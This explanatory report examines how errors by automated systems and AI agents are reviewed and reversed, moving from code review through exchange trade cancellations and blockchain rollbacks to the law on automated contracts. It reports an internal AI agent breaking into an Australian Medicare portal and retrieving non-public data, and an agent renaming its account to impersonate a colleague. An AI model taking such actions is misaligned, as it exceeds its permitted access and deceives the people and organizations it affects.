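A count of reviews can also overstate how much people are checking. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub received no review, and that AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. In projects with both human and AI authors, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But 26% of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of those on human work.

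It isn't clear whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

### Waiting for someone to complain

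A company can save reviewers' time by letting the people affected report mistakes. Online platforms do this when they remove a post at once and reconsider if its author objects. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about such a decision and prohibits platforms from deciding the complaints by automated means alone.

Complaints help catch errors, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users contest 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but the share of all removals that were wrong could be as low as 0.6%, if everyone with a good case complained, or as high as 30%, if the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones. A rising reversal rate could mean worse decisions, better complaints or more generous reviewers.

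Sometimes the people affected don't know that anything has happened. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved public and non-public data. The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show how long the response took:

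| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

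OpenAI found the breach while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could have taken as long as 54 days to detect it, which is longer than the invented company's 30-day window. The agency hadn't noticed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

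The 29 days between August 12 and the email also matter, because OpenAI knew about the break-in but only the agency could repair the portal. When the reviewer and the person who can fix a mistake work for different organizations, the time needed to undo it includes the time the reviewer takes to report it.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. Deleting the test file would not undo the reading.

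### Ranking and grouping the changes

The invented company could rank its 300 changes by risk and have the reviewer check the top 120 instead of a random 120. If the ranking places a grave error in the top 120 nine times out of ten, the reviewer's chance of seeing it rises from 40% to 90%.

The best basis for ranking is less obvious. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners and found that, when judging AI-written pull requests, they put more weight on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than on the usual cues about authorship. Size is a sensible cue for code because larger changes are harder to review, but it would be a bad one for customer records, where changing one digit of a bank account number can do more harm than rewriting a page of notes.

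A ranking may also rate some harmful kind of edit as safe, and then nobody reviews those edits. To catch such mistakes, the company could have the reviewer check the 90 riskiest changes and a random 30 of the remaining 210. If a fault that the ranking misses occurs once a day, the reviewer would have a one-in-seven chance of finding it each day, and a 99% chance of finding it within 30 days.

Grouping similar changes also saves time. Suppose 200 of the day's 300 changes fall into ten groups of 20, such as refunds under the same rule. If the reviewer spends eight minutes on each group and four minutes on each of the other 100 changes, the work takes 80 + 400 = 480 minutes, or one working day. The reviewer would notice if the agent had misread the rule, but could easily miss a single refund that went to the wrong customer. Software should therefore compare the details, such as account numbers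 and amounts, for every item in the group.

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

AI can read all 300 changes, but it may miss bugs in them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. They gave AI reviewers the pull request that had introduced each bug, without telling them it contained a bug, and counted a success if the bug appeared among the reviewer's top five comments.

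The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 pull requests from public projects. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from one large company's private code, where fewer bugs could be spotted from the changed lines alone. The hypothetical agent's mistakes resemble the bugs that can't be spotted that way, because nobody can tell from a new address whether the customer asked for it.

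Half of the public bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and half had surfaced later. Human reviewers therefore score 50% by design. Adding the best AI reviewer raises the total to 82.1%, but its misses overlap with theirs:

| Bugs | Share Claude Opus 5 missed |
|---|---|
| Caught by human reviewers | 20.4% |
| Missed by human reviewers | 35.8% |
| All | 28.1% |

Together, the AI and people missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with the about 14% they would have missed if their misses had been unrelated. The earlier estimate that an automatic check and an approver would together miss 9% of the invented company's email disclosures assumed unrelated misses, so it was probably too low.

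An AI reviewer's mistakes could overlap even more with the agent's own. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. If the invented agent misreads a request and then writes a confident summary of it, an AI reviewer that relies on the summary will approve the mistake. The reviewer should see the customer's original message instead. Using a different model from the agent's may also help, though two models can learn the same error from similar training data.

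The test measures how many known bugs the AI finds, but not how many of its other comments are false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request. At that rate, someone would have to sort through about 1,800 comments a day on the hypothetical agent's changes. Reading only its top comment on each pull request would have caught about 42% of the known bugs.

AI comments can also distract people. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. An AI reviewer may therefore be more useful for choosing which changes a person should check than for commenting on every change.

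### Slowing the agent to the reviewers' pace

The company could cap the number of unreviewed changes, for example at 600. The agent would run freely for about three days and then make new changes only as the reviewer cleared old ones. No change would wait more than five working days, well within the 30-day window.

Capping the agent's changes at the number reviewers can check is the only option that keeps human review complete and prompt without hiring anyone, but it gives up much of the benefit of using an agent. The other 180 changes a day would have to wait or go back to staff. A less restrictive version would cap only changes that have a short undo window or could cause a large loss, and reviewers would check a sample of the rest.

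A limit also puts pressure on the reviewer to approve quickly, because approvals get the agent moving again. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The invented company should therefore plant known mistakes in the queue and tighten the limit if the reviewer starts missing them.

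Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard for AI laboratories. In their "comprehension audit", independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work. Repeated failures lead to a rollback. The audit tests whether the people approving the work still understand it, which a backlog count can't measure. No laboratory has tried it yet.

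### Whether results are easier to judge than plans

Reviewing afterwards makes most sense if people judge results better than plans, as Patil and colleagues assumed. Code review offers some support for this assumption. About half the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected for their test came to light only after the code was merged, when people using the software noticed problems that reviewers had missed. But the collection can't include bugs that nobody found, and users may take months to report the ones they do find.

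The failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined are less encouraging, because having evidence of a mistake available was not enough to get it corrected. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These were agents checking their own or one another's work, not human reviewers.

One run shows how a reviewer could judge the result correctly and miss the damage. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone checking the result would see that there was no server, but would have no reason to look at the list of user accounts, where the wrong name remained.

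Results can also look normal when the process has broken down. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the controlling agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who saw only the answer wouldn't know this had happened.

Patil and colleagues themselves pointed out that success or failure often becomes clear only from the combined result of many actions, as with the mistaken refunds that added up to €90,000.

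The assumption holds best when the reviewer has an independent standard. Anyone can compare a refund with the price on the order, however capable the agent that issued it. Without such a standard, a more capable agent makes the reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer may not know what a better result would have looked like. Reviewers may also lose skill as they rely on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

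Some results also appear too late for a review to catch them. Suppose a more capable agent rewrites the invented company's refund policy to save money. After a month, the reviewer can see that refunds have fallen, but not whether customers will leave over the next year. Once customers have left, the company may be unable to win them back. A person should therefore approve the new policy before it takes effect, even though restoring the old text would take seconds.

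## When authorities cancel completed trades and blockchain transactions

The invented company can restore its own records, but if an agent sells shares by mistake, the buyer has a claim to them and the company can't simply take them back. A stock exchange's rules let it cancel ("bust") a completed trade. On a blockchain, nobody has that power by default, although people have several times created it after a large theft or error.

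### How an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges call a trade "clearly erroneous" when one of its terms is obviously wrong, such as the price, the number of shares or the security. Under IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, the procedure at that exchange works like this:

1. The broker that sent the mistaken order asks for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. Only members of the exchange can ask, so an investor has to go through a broker.
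2. An official compares the price with a reference price, which is normally the last sale reported on any market just before the trade.
3. If the gap reaches a set percentage, the official declares the trade void. The decision generally comes within 30 minutes of the request, and no later than the next morning's opening.
4. A member firm affected by the decision has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of one exchange representative and two people from other member firms. If the panel upholds the decision, whoever appealed pays $500.

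The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has a similar rule for trades made away from exchanges. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, FINRA officers start most reviews. An appeal doesn't suspend the cancellation, according to *11894. Review by the Uniform Practice Code (“UPC”) Committee*, and nobody can appeal a ruling FINRA makes jointly with other markets. The parties can still take their dispute to arbitration.

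A wrong quantity fits the definition of a clear error, but the test in step 2 depends only on price. If an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, all near the market price, the trade stands. The rule keeps absurd prices out of the market but gives little help to a trader who makes an expensive mistake at a normal price. Even trades at bad prices often stand, as most of Knight Capital's did in 2012.

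Most trades during normal hours no longer qualify for review. FINRA (2022) proposed this limit, and Nasdaq (2022) rewrote its rule similarly. Exchanges now rely mainly on price bands, which block trades at prices too far from recent ones. Some trades still qualify for review, such as those in stocks that the bands don't cover, those made during a halt, and those that a system fault let through outside the bands.

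### A $40 share sold for $37

Suppose an agent sells a share for $37 when the reference price is $40, a gap of 7.5%. The outcome depends on the stock and the time of day. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives price bands of 5% for the first tier of stocks, mostly the larger ones, and 10% for the rest. The table uses those percentages and assumes the bands are also centered on $40.

| When and what the agent sells | Limit | Outcome at $37 |
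|---|---|---|
| Normal hours, first-tier stock | Band blocks sales below $38 | The sale shouldn't happen |
| Normal hours, other stock with bands | Band blocks sales below $36 | The sale stands, without review |
| Normal hours, stock without bands | Exchange cancels at 5% or more | The exchange cancels it if the broker asks in time |
| Before or after normal hours | Exchange cancels at 10% or more | The sale stands |

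Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, with temporary bands set 20% away from recent prices, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). A $40 share could then trade at anything from $32 to $48. Nasdaq also plans to use its clearly erroneous rule at night, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). If the usual 10% threshold applies, the exchange could cancel a sale at $34 even though the bands allowed it. But the agent's broker would have only 30 minutes to request the cancellation, and the agent's owner may well be asleep. Officials can extend the deadline to an hour for extreme prices, which here would mean a sale below $28.

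When a series of trades over several days is based on the same badly wrong information about a newly issued security, exchange officials can void all the trades that have not reached their settlement date, regardless of price.

### The 60% line in May 2010

Many of these procedures date from the aftermath of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 5% in five minutes that afternoon and recovered most of the drop almost as quickly. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that one stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. She attributed such prices to "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Automated sell orders accepted them because no other offers were left.

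After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC and the futures regulator later counted more than 20,000 such trades, in over 300 securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

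For a $40 share, the cutoff for cancelling a sale was $16. An investor who had sold at $15 got the share back, while one who had sold at $17 lost $23. The exchanges chose the percentage after the trades had happened, so nobody could have taken it into account. For trades that still qualify for review, today's rules set the threshold in advance, at 30% for events that affect 20 or more securities within five minutes. That would have moved the cutoff to $28, but any cutoff would treat some sellers a dollar apart differently.

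Cancellation can also hurt people who made no mistake, when it undoes a purchase but not the sale that followed. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares at $10 during the crash and sold them seconds later at $20. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was 75% below the reference price, but lets the sale stand because its price was only 50% below. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40, spending $40,000 to cover a sale that brought in $20,000. The trader expected a $10,000 profit and instead loses $20,000.

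### Canceling a whole morning of nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went much further on March 8, 2022. The price of nickel had doubled within hours to more than $100,000 a metric ton, according to Reuters' *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* (2024). The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and later that day canceled all of that morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, as Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades* describes.

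The LME canceled trades regardless of price, so even a buyer who had paid close to the previous day's price lost the trade. It feared that demands for nearly $20 billion in extra collateral would push several of its member firms into default. Canceling the trades spared those firms but took gains away from people who had sold at high prices. Elliott, a hedge fund, put its lost net profit at about $456 million, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Court of Appeal dismisses challenge against London Metal Exchange nickel ruling*.

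Hedged traders had the same problem as in 2010. A trader who had bought nickel elsewhere at $88,000 a ton and sold it on the LME at $90,000 expected to make $2,000 a ton however the price moved. Once the LME canceled the sale, the trader was left with the nickel and no buyer, and would lose $38,000 a ton if the price fell to $50,000.

Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued, and the High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. In the ruling, quoted in City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*, it held that the LME was legally required to have the power to cancel trades after extreme price movements. UK law largely shields exchanges from ordinary damages claims when they act as regulators, but Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange*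 (2024) notes an exception for human rights claims. Elliott therefore argued that the LME had interfered with its property.

According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the court agreed that the trades were Elliott's property but ruled that Elliott had only ever held them subject to the LME's power to cancel. The LME therefore acted lawfully, though this doesn't show that it acted well.

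The case that the LME acted badly rests mostly on what happened before the cancellation. In March 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million after finding that the junior staff on duty overnight had switched off the price bands as nickel climbed, which let the price rise faster. The LME has since introduced daily price limits, generally 15% for its main metals, and made members report the positions they hold away from the exchange. Nickel had closed at about $48,000 the day before, so a 15% limit would have stopped it at roughly $55,000, and far fewer trades, if any, would have needed canceling.

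### Why a blockchain has no one to call

A blockchain is a ledger with matching copies kept by many independent computers. Some of these computers, called validators (or miners, in Bitcoin's case), add new transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, as in the hash chain described earlier for audit logs. To move coins, the owner signs the transfer with a private key. Normally nobody else can sign for the owner, so no official can send the coins back, and a thief can pass them on within seconds.

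After a theft or a software fault, people have created a substitute for that official in three ways:

- Most validators abandon the recent blocks and build a different history from an earlier point. This removes the bad transaction, along with every transaction that came after it.
- Developers write new software that moves the funds, and validators install it. The history stays as it was, and so do unrelated payments.
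- Validators refuse to process transactions from certain addresses, or the company that issued a token blocks them. Freezing funds stops a thief from spending them but doesn't return them to anyone.

The first two need broad agreement, because anyone who objects can keep running the old software.

### Rewriting the recent history

Bitcoin's users replaced part of its transaction history in August 2010, after someone submitted a transaction that created about 184 billion bitcoins. The system is supposed to stop at 21 million. The transaction paid out two amounts whose sum exceeded the largest number the software could store, so the total wrapped around to a tiny value and passed the software's check.

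Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, published a fix within about five hours. Miners who installed it ignored the faulty block and built on the one before it. By the next day, after 53 blocks, their chain had overtaken the faulty one, and the 184 billion bitcoins ceased to exist. Miners could include ordinary payments again in the new chain, but miners who had extended the faulty one lost their rewards. Bitcoin was still tiny, and few outside systems depended on it.

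Reversing transactions was much harder on the Flow blockchain in December 2025. An attacker exploited a software flaw to create counterfeit tokens and took about $3.9 million. Validators halted the network, and the foundation behind Flow proposed restoring it to its state before the attack, which would have erased several hours of legitimate transactions.

Bridge operators, whose services move tokens between blockchains, objected. If a user had moved $1,000 out of Flow during those hours, a rollback would restore the money on Flow without removing it from the other blockchain, so the user would have it twice. Another user who had moved $1,000 into Flow would lose it. The foundation instead kept the transaction history and set about destroying the counterfeit tokens.

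### Moving or freezing the funds

Ethereum's developers chose the second route in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June, an attacker drained it of about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The fund's own code kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave the developers time to reverse the theft. On July 20, 33 days after the attack, new software moved the fund's ether into a program from which investors could reclaim it.

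The change left unrelated payments in place, but a minority rejected it and kept running the old software. Their version continues as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins. Anyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both chains. At first a payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, and some exchanges lost coins when customers copied payments from one chain to the other.

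In February 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's staff had approved the transfer because a tampered screen showed them a routine one. Some prominent people in the industry called for Ethereum to reverse the theft, but its developers declined. Ethereum's software had worked as designed, the thieves could move the money at once, and a huge number of loans and trades now depended on later transactions. Companies that could freeze tokens froze about $40 million, less than 3% of the loss. Bybit covered the rest with loans and purchases of ether, and kept paying withdrawals.

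Validators on the Sui blockchain reacted faster when an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, in May 2025. Within hours, they were refusing transactions from the attacker's addresses, which trapped about $162 million. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators couldn't freeze it. A week later, validators holding about 91% of the voting weight approved new software that moved the trapped funds without the attacker's signature. Cetus reopened in June using the recovered money, its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation.

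The thief had no good claim to the money, but the vote also showed that Sui's validators can take coins from an owner who hasn't signed anything. Customers will probably find that reassuring if they expect the next target to be another thief, and alarming if they think it could be them.

### An error that never reached the blockchain

In February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give customers cash prizes, typically 2,000 won (less than $2). An employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won, and the exchange credited several hundred accounts with a total of 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion and more than ten times what it held.

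Bithumb blocked the accounts within about 35 minutes and took back 99.7% of the credits. The bitcoins were entries in its own database and had never moved on the blockchain, so it could correct them much as the invented company corrects a phone number. But customers had already sold nearly 1,800 of them, which briefly pushed down the price on Bithumb and hurt other customers who sold in the panic. Bithumb promised to compensate those other customers. If anyone had withdrawn coins to a private wallet before Bithumb blocked the accounts, it would have had to ask for them back.

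### How the cases compare

| Case | Time to reverse or freeze | Rule in advance | Effect on other transactions | Who lost out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2010 | Same evening | Power to cancel, but no 60% line | Broke some hedges | Buyers at low prices, and sellers just inside the line |
| LME nickel, 2022 | Same day | Broad power, no price test | Voided a whole morning's nickel trades | Sellers at high prices |
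| Bitcoin, 2010 | By the next day | None | Miners redid about 50 blocks | Miners on the abandoned chain |
| The DAO, 2016 | 33 days | None | Split the network in two | The attacker, on the main chain |
| Bybit, 2025 | Almost all never reversed | None | None | Bybit |
| Cetus, 2025 | Hours to freeze, a week to vote | None | Few | Cetus, for money that had left Sui |
| Flow, 2025 | Network halted within hours | None | Several hours of payments at risk until the plan changed | Token holders, as the price fell |
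| Bithumb, 2026 | 35 minutes | Control of its own database | Sales of about 1,800 bitcoins | Mostly Bithumb |

The speed of a reversal depended less on the amount or the technology than on whether the people in charge could still reach the money and how many others had to agree. Bithumb corrected a $40 billion error in 35 minutes, while Flow's foundation had to rework its plan over $3.9 million. The DAO's investors got their money back after a month only because the attacker couldn't spend it in the meantime.

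Eight famous cases can't show how often reversal works, because people hear about billion-dollar thefts and network splits but not about a broker who asked for a cancellation after 31 minutes.

### Finality or cancellation

The argument for leaving transactions alone is that other people rely on them. A shop ships goods once it has been paid, and a lender lends against coins in an account. Finality also encourages people to buy during a crash. If the trader who bought at $10 expects the exchange to cancel the purchase, staying out is safer, and the price falls further. An authority that can reverse transactions also comes under pressure to do so, from members close to default in the LME's case and potentially from governments in Sui's.

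On the other hand, a sale at a penny doesn't reflect what a share is worth, and there seems to be little to gain from protecting such a sale or a thief's claim to stolen coins. Cancellation can also protect people outside the trade. If several LME members had defaulted together, the losses could have spread to firms that never traded nickel.

Cancellation seems easiest to justify when anyone can see the error, few people have relied on it, and the criteria were public beforehand. Canceling Bitcoin's 184 billion extra coins easily met the first two conditions, though no rule covered it. The nickel trades are the hardest case because the LME canceled ordinary trades along with the extreme ones. Price bands avoid most of this dispute by blocking trades before they happen, so nobody relies on a hedge that is later canceled.

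A company whose agent trades shares or sends cryptocurrency shouldn't count those actions as reversible just because authorities might cancel them. They fail Waghmare and Sufi's test for a restorable action, since no trader can cancel a completed trade alone. The company can protect itself better with a limit order, which tells the broker the worst price the company will accept. With a limit of $39.50, the agent would not have sold its $40 share at $37.

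## Legal rights to undo errors in automated transactions

Most purchases don't happen on an exchange, so no official can cancel them. If an AI agent orders too much from an online shop, the buyer has to persuade the shop to take the goods back or find a legal right to undo the order. Laws on automated transactions contain such rights, but lawmakers wrote most of them for a person who makes a mistake on someone else's website.

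### Typing 100 instead of 10

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted. Section 10 lets a person cancel a mistaken order if five conditions are met (Uniform Law Commission, 2020). For example, a buyer who wants ten boxes of printer paper at $30 each might type 100 into a shop's website and order $3,000 of paper instead of $300.

| Condition | Met if | Not met if |
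|---|---|---|
| A person makes the error while dealing with another party's electronic agent | The buyer types the wrong number into the shop's automated website | The shop's staff take the order by email |
| The agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | The website places the order at the first click | The website shows "100 boxes, $3,000" and asks the buyer to confirm |
| The person gives prompt notice | The buyer tells the shop the same day that the order was a mistake and they don't intend to be bound by it | The buyer notices the mistake but waits a month |
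| The person takes reasonable steps to return what they received | The buyer follows the shop's instructions for sending back the boxes | The buyer ignores the instructions |
| The person has not benefited | The boxes are unopened | The buyer has used or resold some of them |

The last condition may prevent a buyer from cancelling after opening one of the ten boxes they wanted, because the right applies to the whole order, not just the 90 extra boxes. According to the official comments, a buyer also can't cancel after receiving information, because seeing it is already a benefit, or after receiving something whose value changed before they could return it.

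The second condition probably excludes most online purchases, since under the official comments a confirmation screen gives the buyer enough of a chance to correct an error. A buyer who clicks through that screen without reading it still loses the right. But a shop without such a screen can't remove the right through its terms and conditions.

A buyer who does not meet all of these conditions has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake. Relief under that law often depends on whether the other side knew or had reason to know about the error.

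### When the buyer's own agent makes the mistake

Suppose the buyer asks an AI agent for 10 boxes and the agent orders 100. UETA treats the agent as the buyer's tool, so its order counts as the buyer's own. Two agents can form a binding contract without any person reviewing it. The official comments limit the right to cancel to human errors and call an agent's mistake a "system error". The buyer has to rely on any safeguards agreed with the shop, or on the law of mistake.

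Some commentators read UETA more favorably to consumers. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) interprets it as letting users reverse a transaction if their own agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. This reading fits poorly with the text, which requires the person to have made the error while dealing with another party's agent.

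The broad reading is more plausible if an AI company runs the agent and the buyer gives it a wrong instruction, because the buyer has then arguably made an error while dealing with that company's agent. But section 10 is written for cases where the party whose agent the buyer dealt with also received the order and sent the goods, whereas here the AI company ran the agent and the shop sent the paper. Courts don't have to follow the official comments, so they could still adopt the broad reading.

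Agreed safeguards are a more reliable protection. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a spending limit for a consumer's agent. If a shop had agreed to check orders against a $500 limit and accepted a $3,000 order without checking, the buyer would have a good case for canceling it. Few consumers can negotiate with every shop, though, so shopping platforms or payment companies would probably have to set up such limits.

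Commentators also disagree about who should bear the loss. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that businesses should have to keep their chatbots' promises, because they choose to use chatbots and control how they are set up. It cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The same reasoning implies that buyers should pay for their agents' mistakes, although a consumer has much less control over a purchased agent than an airline has over its own chatbot.

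The buyer may not be able to recover the loss from the agent's developer either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats AI systems as products. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost through a payment error (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns retailers that they may be unable to hold consumers to every purchase an agent makes, and may have to bear the cost while a dispute continues.

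### Two United Nations rules

Article 14 of the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 resembles UETA's rule but doesn't apply to consumer purchases. It lets someone who makes an input error in another party's automated system withdraw the part of the message containing the error. An office manager who ordered pens and mistakenly entered 100 boxes of paper instead of ten could withdraw the paper order and keep the pen order, but couldn't require the shop to supply ten boxes. Like UETA's rule, Article 14 covers only human errors.

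In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that deals with machine errors directly. As UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law, the starting point is that anyone who uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, makes an exception. The other party can't rely on a system's action if both of these are true:

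- The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If an agent orders 100 boxes by mistake from an office-supplies shop that often receives orders of that size, the shop has no reason to suspect an error, so the buyer would probably have to pay. If the agent orders 100,000 boxes for delivery to a one-bedroom apartment, the shop should realize that the order is a mistake. Article 8 therefore helps mainly with absurd errors, much like the rules that let exchanges cancel trades only at extreme prices.

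The first condition may also be hard to meet. UNCITRAL lists information about how the system works as one factor in what a user could have expected, although it says users may not easily understand that information. If the agent's provider has warned the buyer that the agent sometimes orders the wrong quantity, the buyer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the error.

| | UETA section 10, paragraph 2 | UN Convention, Article 14 | UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 8 |
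|---|---|---|---|
| Whose error it covers | A person's | A person's | An automated system's |
| Must the other side have had reason to notice? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a chance to correct remove the right? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |
| Can a contract exclude it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where it applies | US states that have adopted it | Business contracts covered by the Convention | Countries that choose to enact it |

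Some people who worked on the Model Law thought Article 8 was unnecessary and might interfere with existing contract law. Businesses can also settle the question in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute hasn't approved them yet.

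### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between two computer programs began with a password change. In April 2017, Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed several passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders supplying its market. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's own market began to run out of orders. The mistake then spread:

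1. With so few orders left, Quoine's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans.
2. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
3. B2C2, a trading firm, had software that normally based its prices on other orders. Because there were too few, it used a preset fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether.
4. The programs completed 13 trades at about that price, when the market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin.

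B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible. Quoine had posted on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake.

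In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the customers' mistake made the contracts void. They held that the customers hadn't been mistaken about the terms, because both programs had set the price as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, which isn't enough to void a contract under the ordinary rule on mistake.

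The majority also held that B2C2 didn't have the necessary knowledge of any mistake. Since no person had taken part in the trades, the judges considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

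Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades and the state of the market. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which effectively answered that question. Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because no outsider had acquired a claim to the bitcoin and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

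The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. It also held that parties who chose to trade by algorithm, without reserving a right to check each contract, couldn't ask a court to give them one later. This approach makes contracts more predictable, but it disadvantages a company that lets its agent act first, because its reviewers find mistakes only after the contract exists. Mance's test would help such a company, though its trading partners would be less sure that a completed deal was final.

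It isn't clear how the majority's test would apply to a language model. Quoine's and B2C2's programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace each price to a programmer's decision. Language models usually aren't deterministic, and a developer can't know in advance what one will order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem. The trial judge expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

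### Citibank's $900 million mistake

A recipient may have a right to keep a payment even when everyone agrees it was a mistake. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent more than $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022).

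Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that Citibank's software sent any payment out of the bank unless staff overrode the default setting. Three people had to enter, check and approve the transfer, and none noticed the error. Citibank discovered it the next day. Choate (2022) reports that some lenders agreed to return about $385 million in total, but others refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million.

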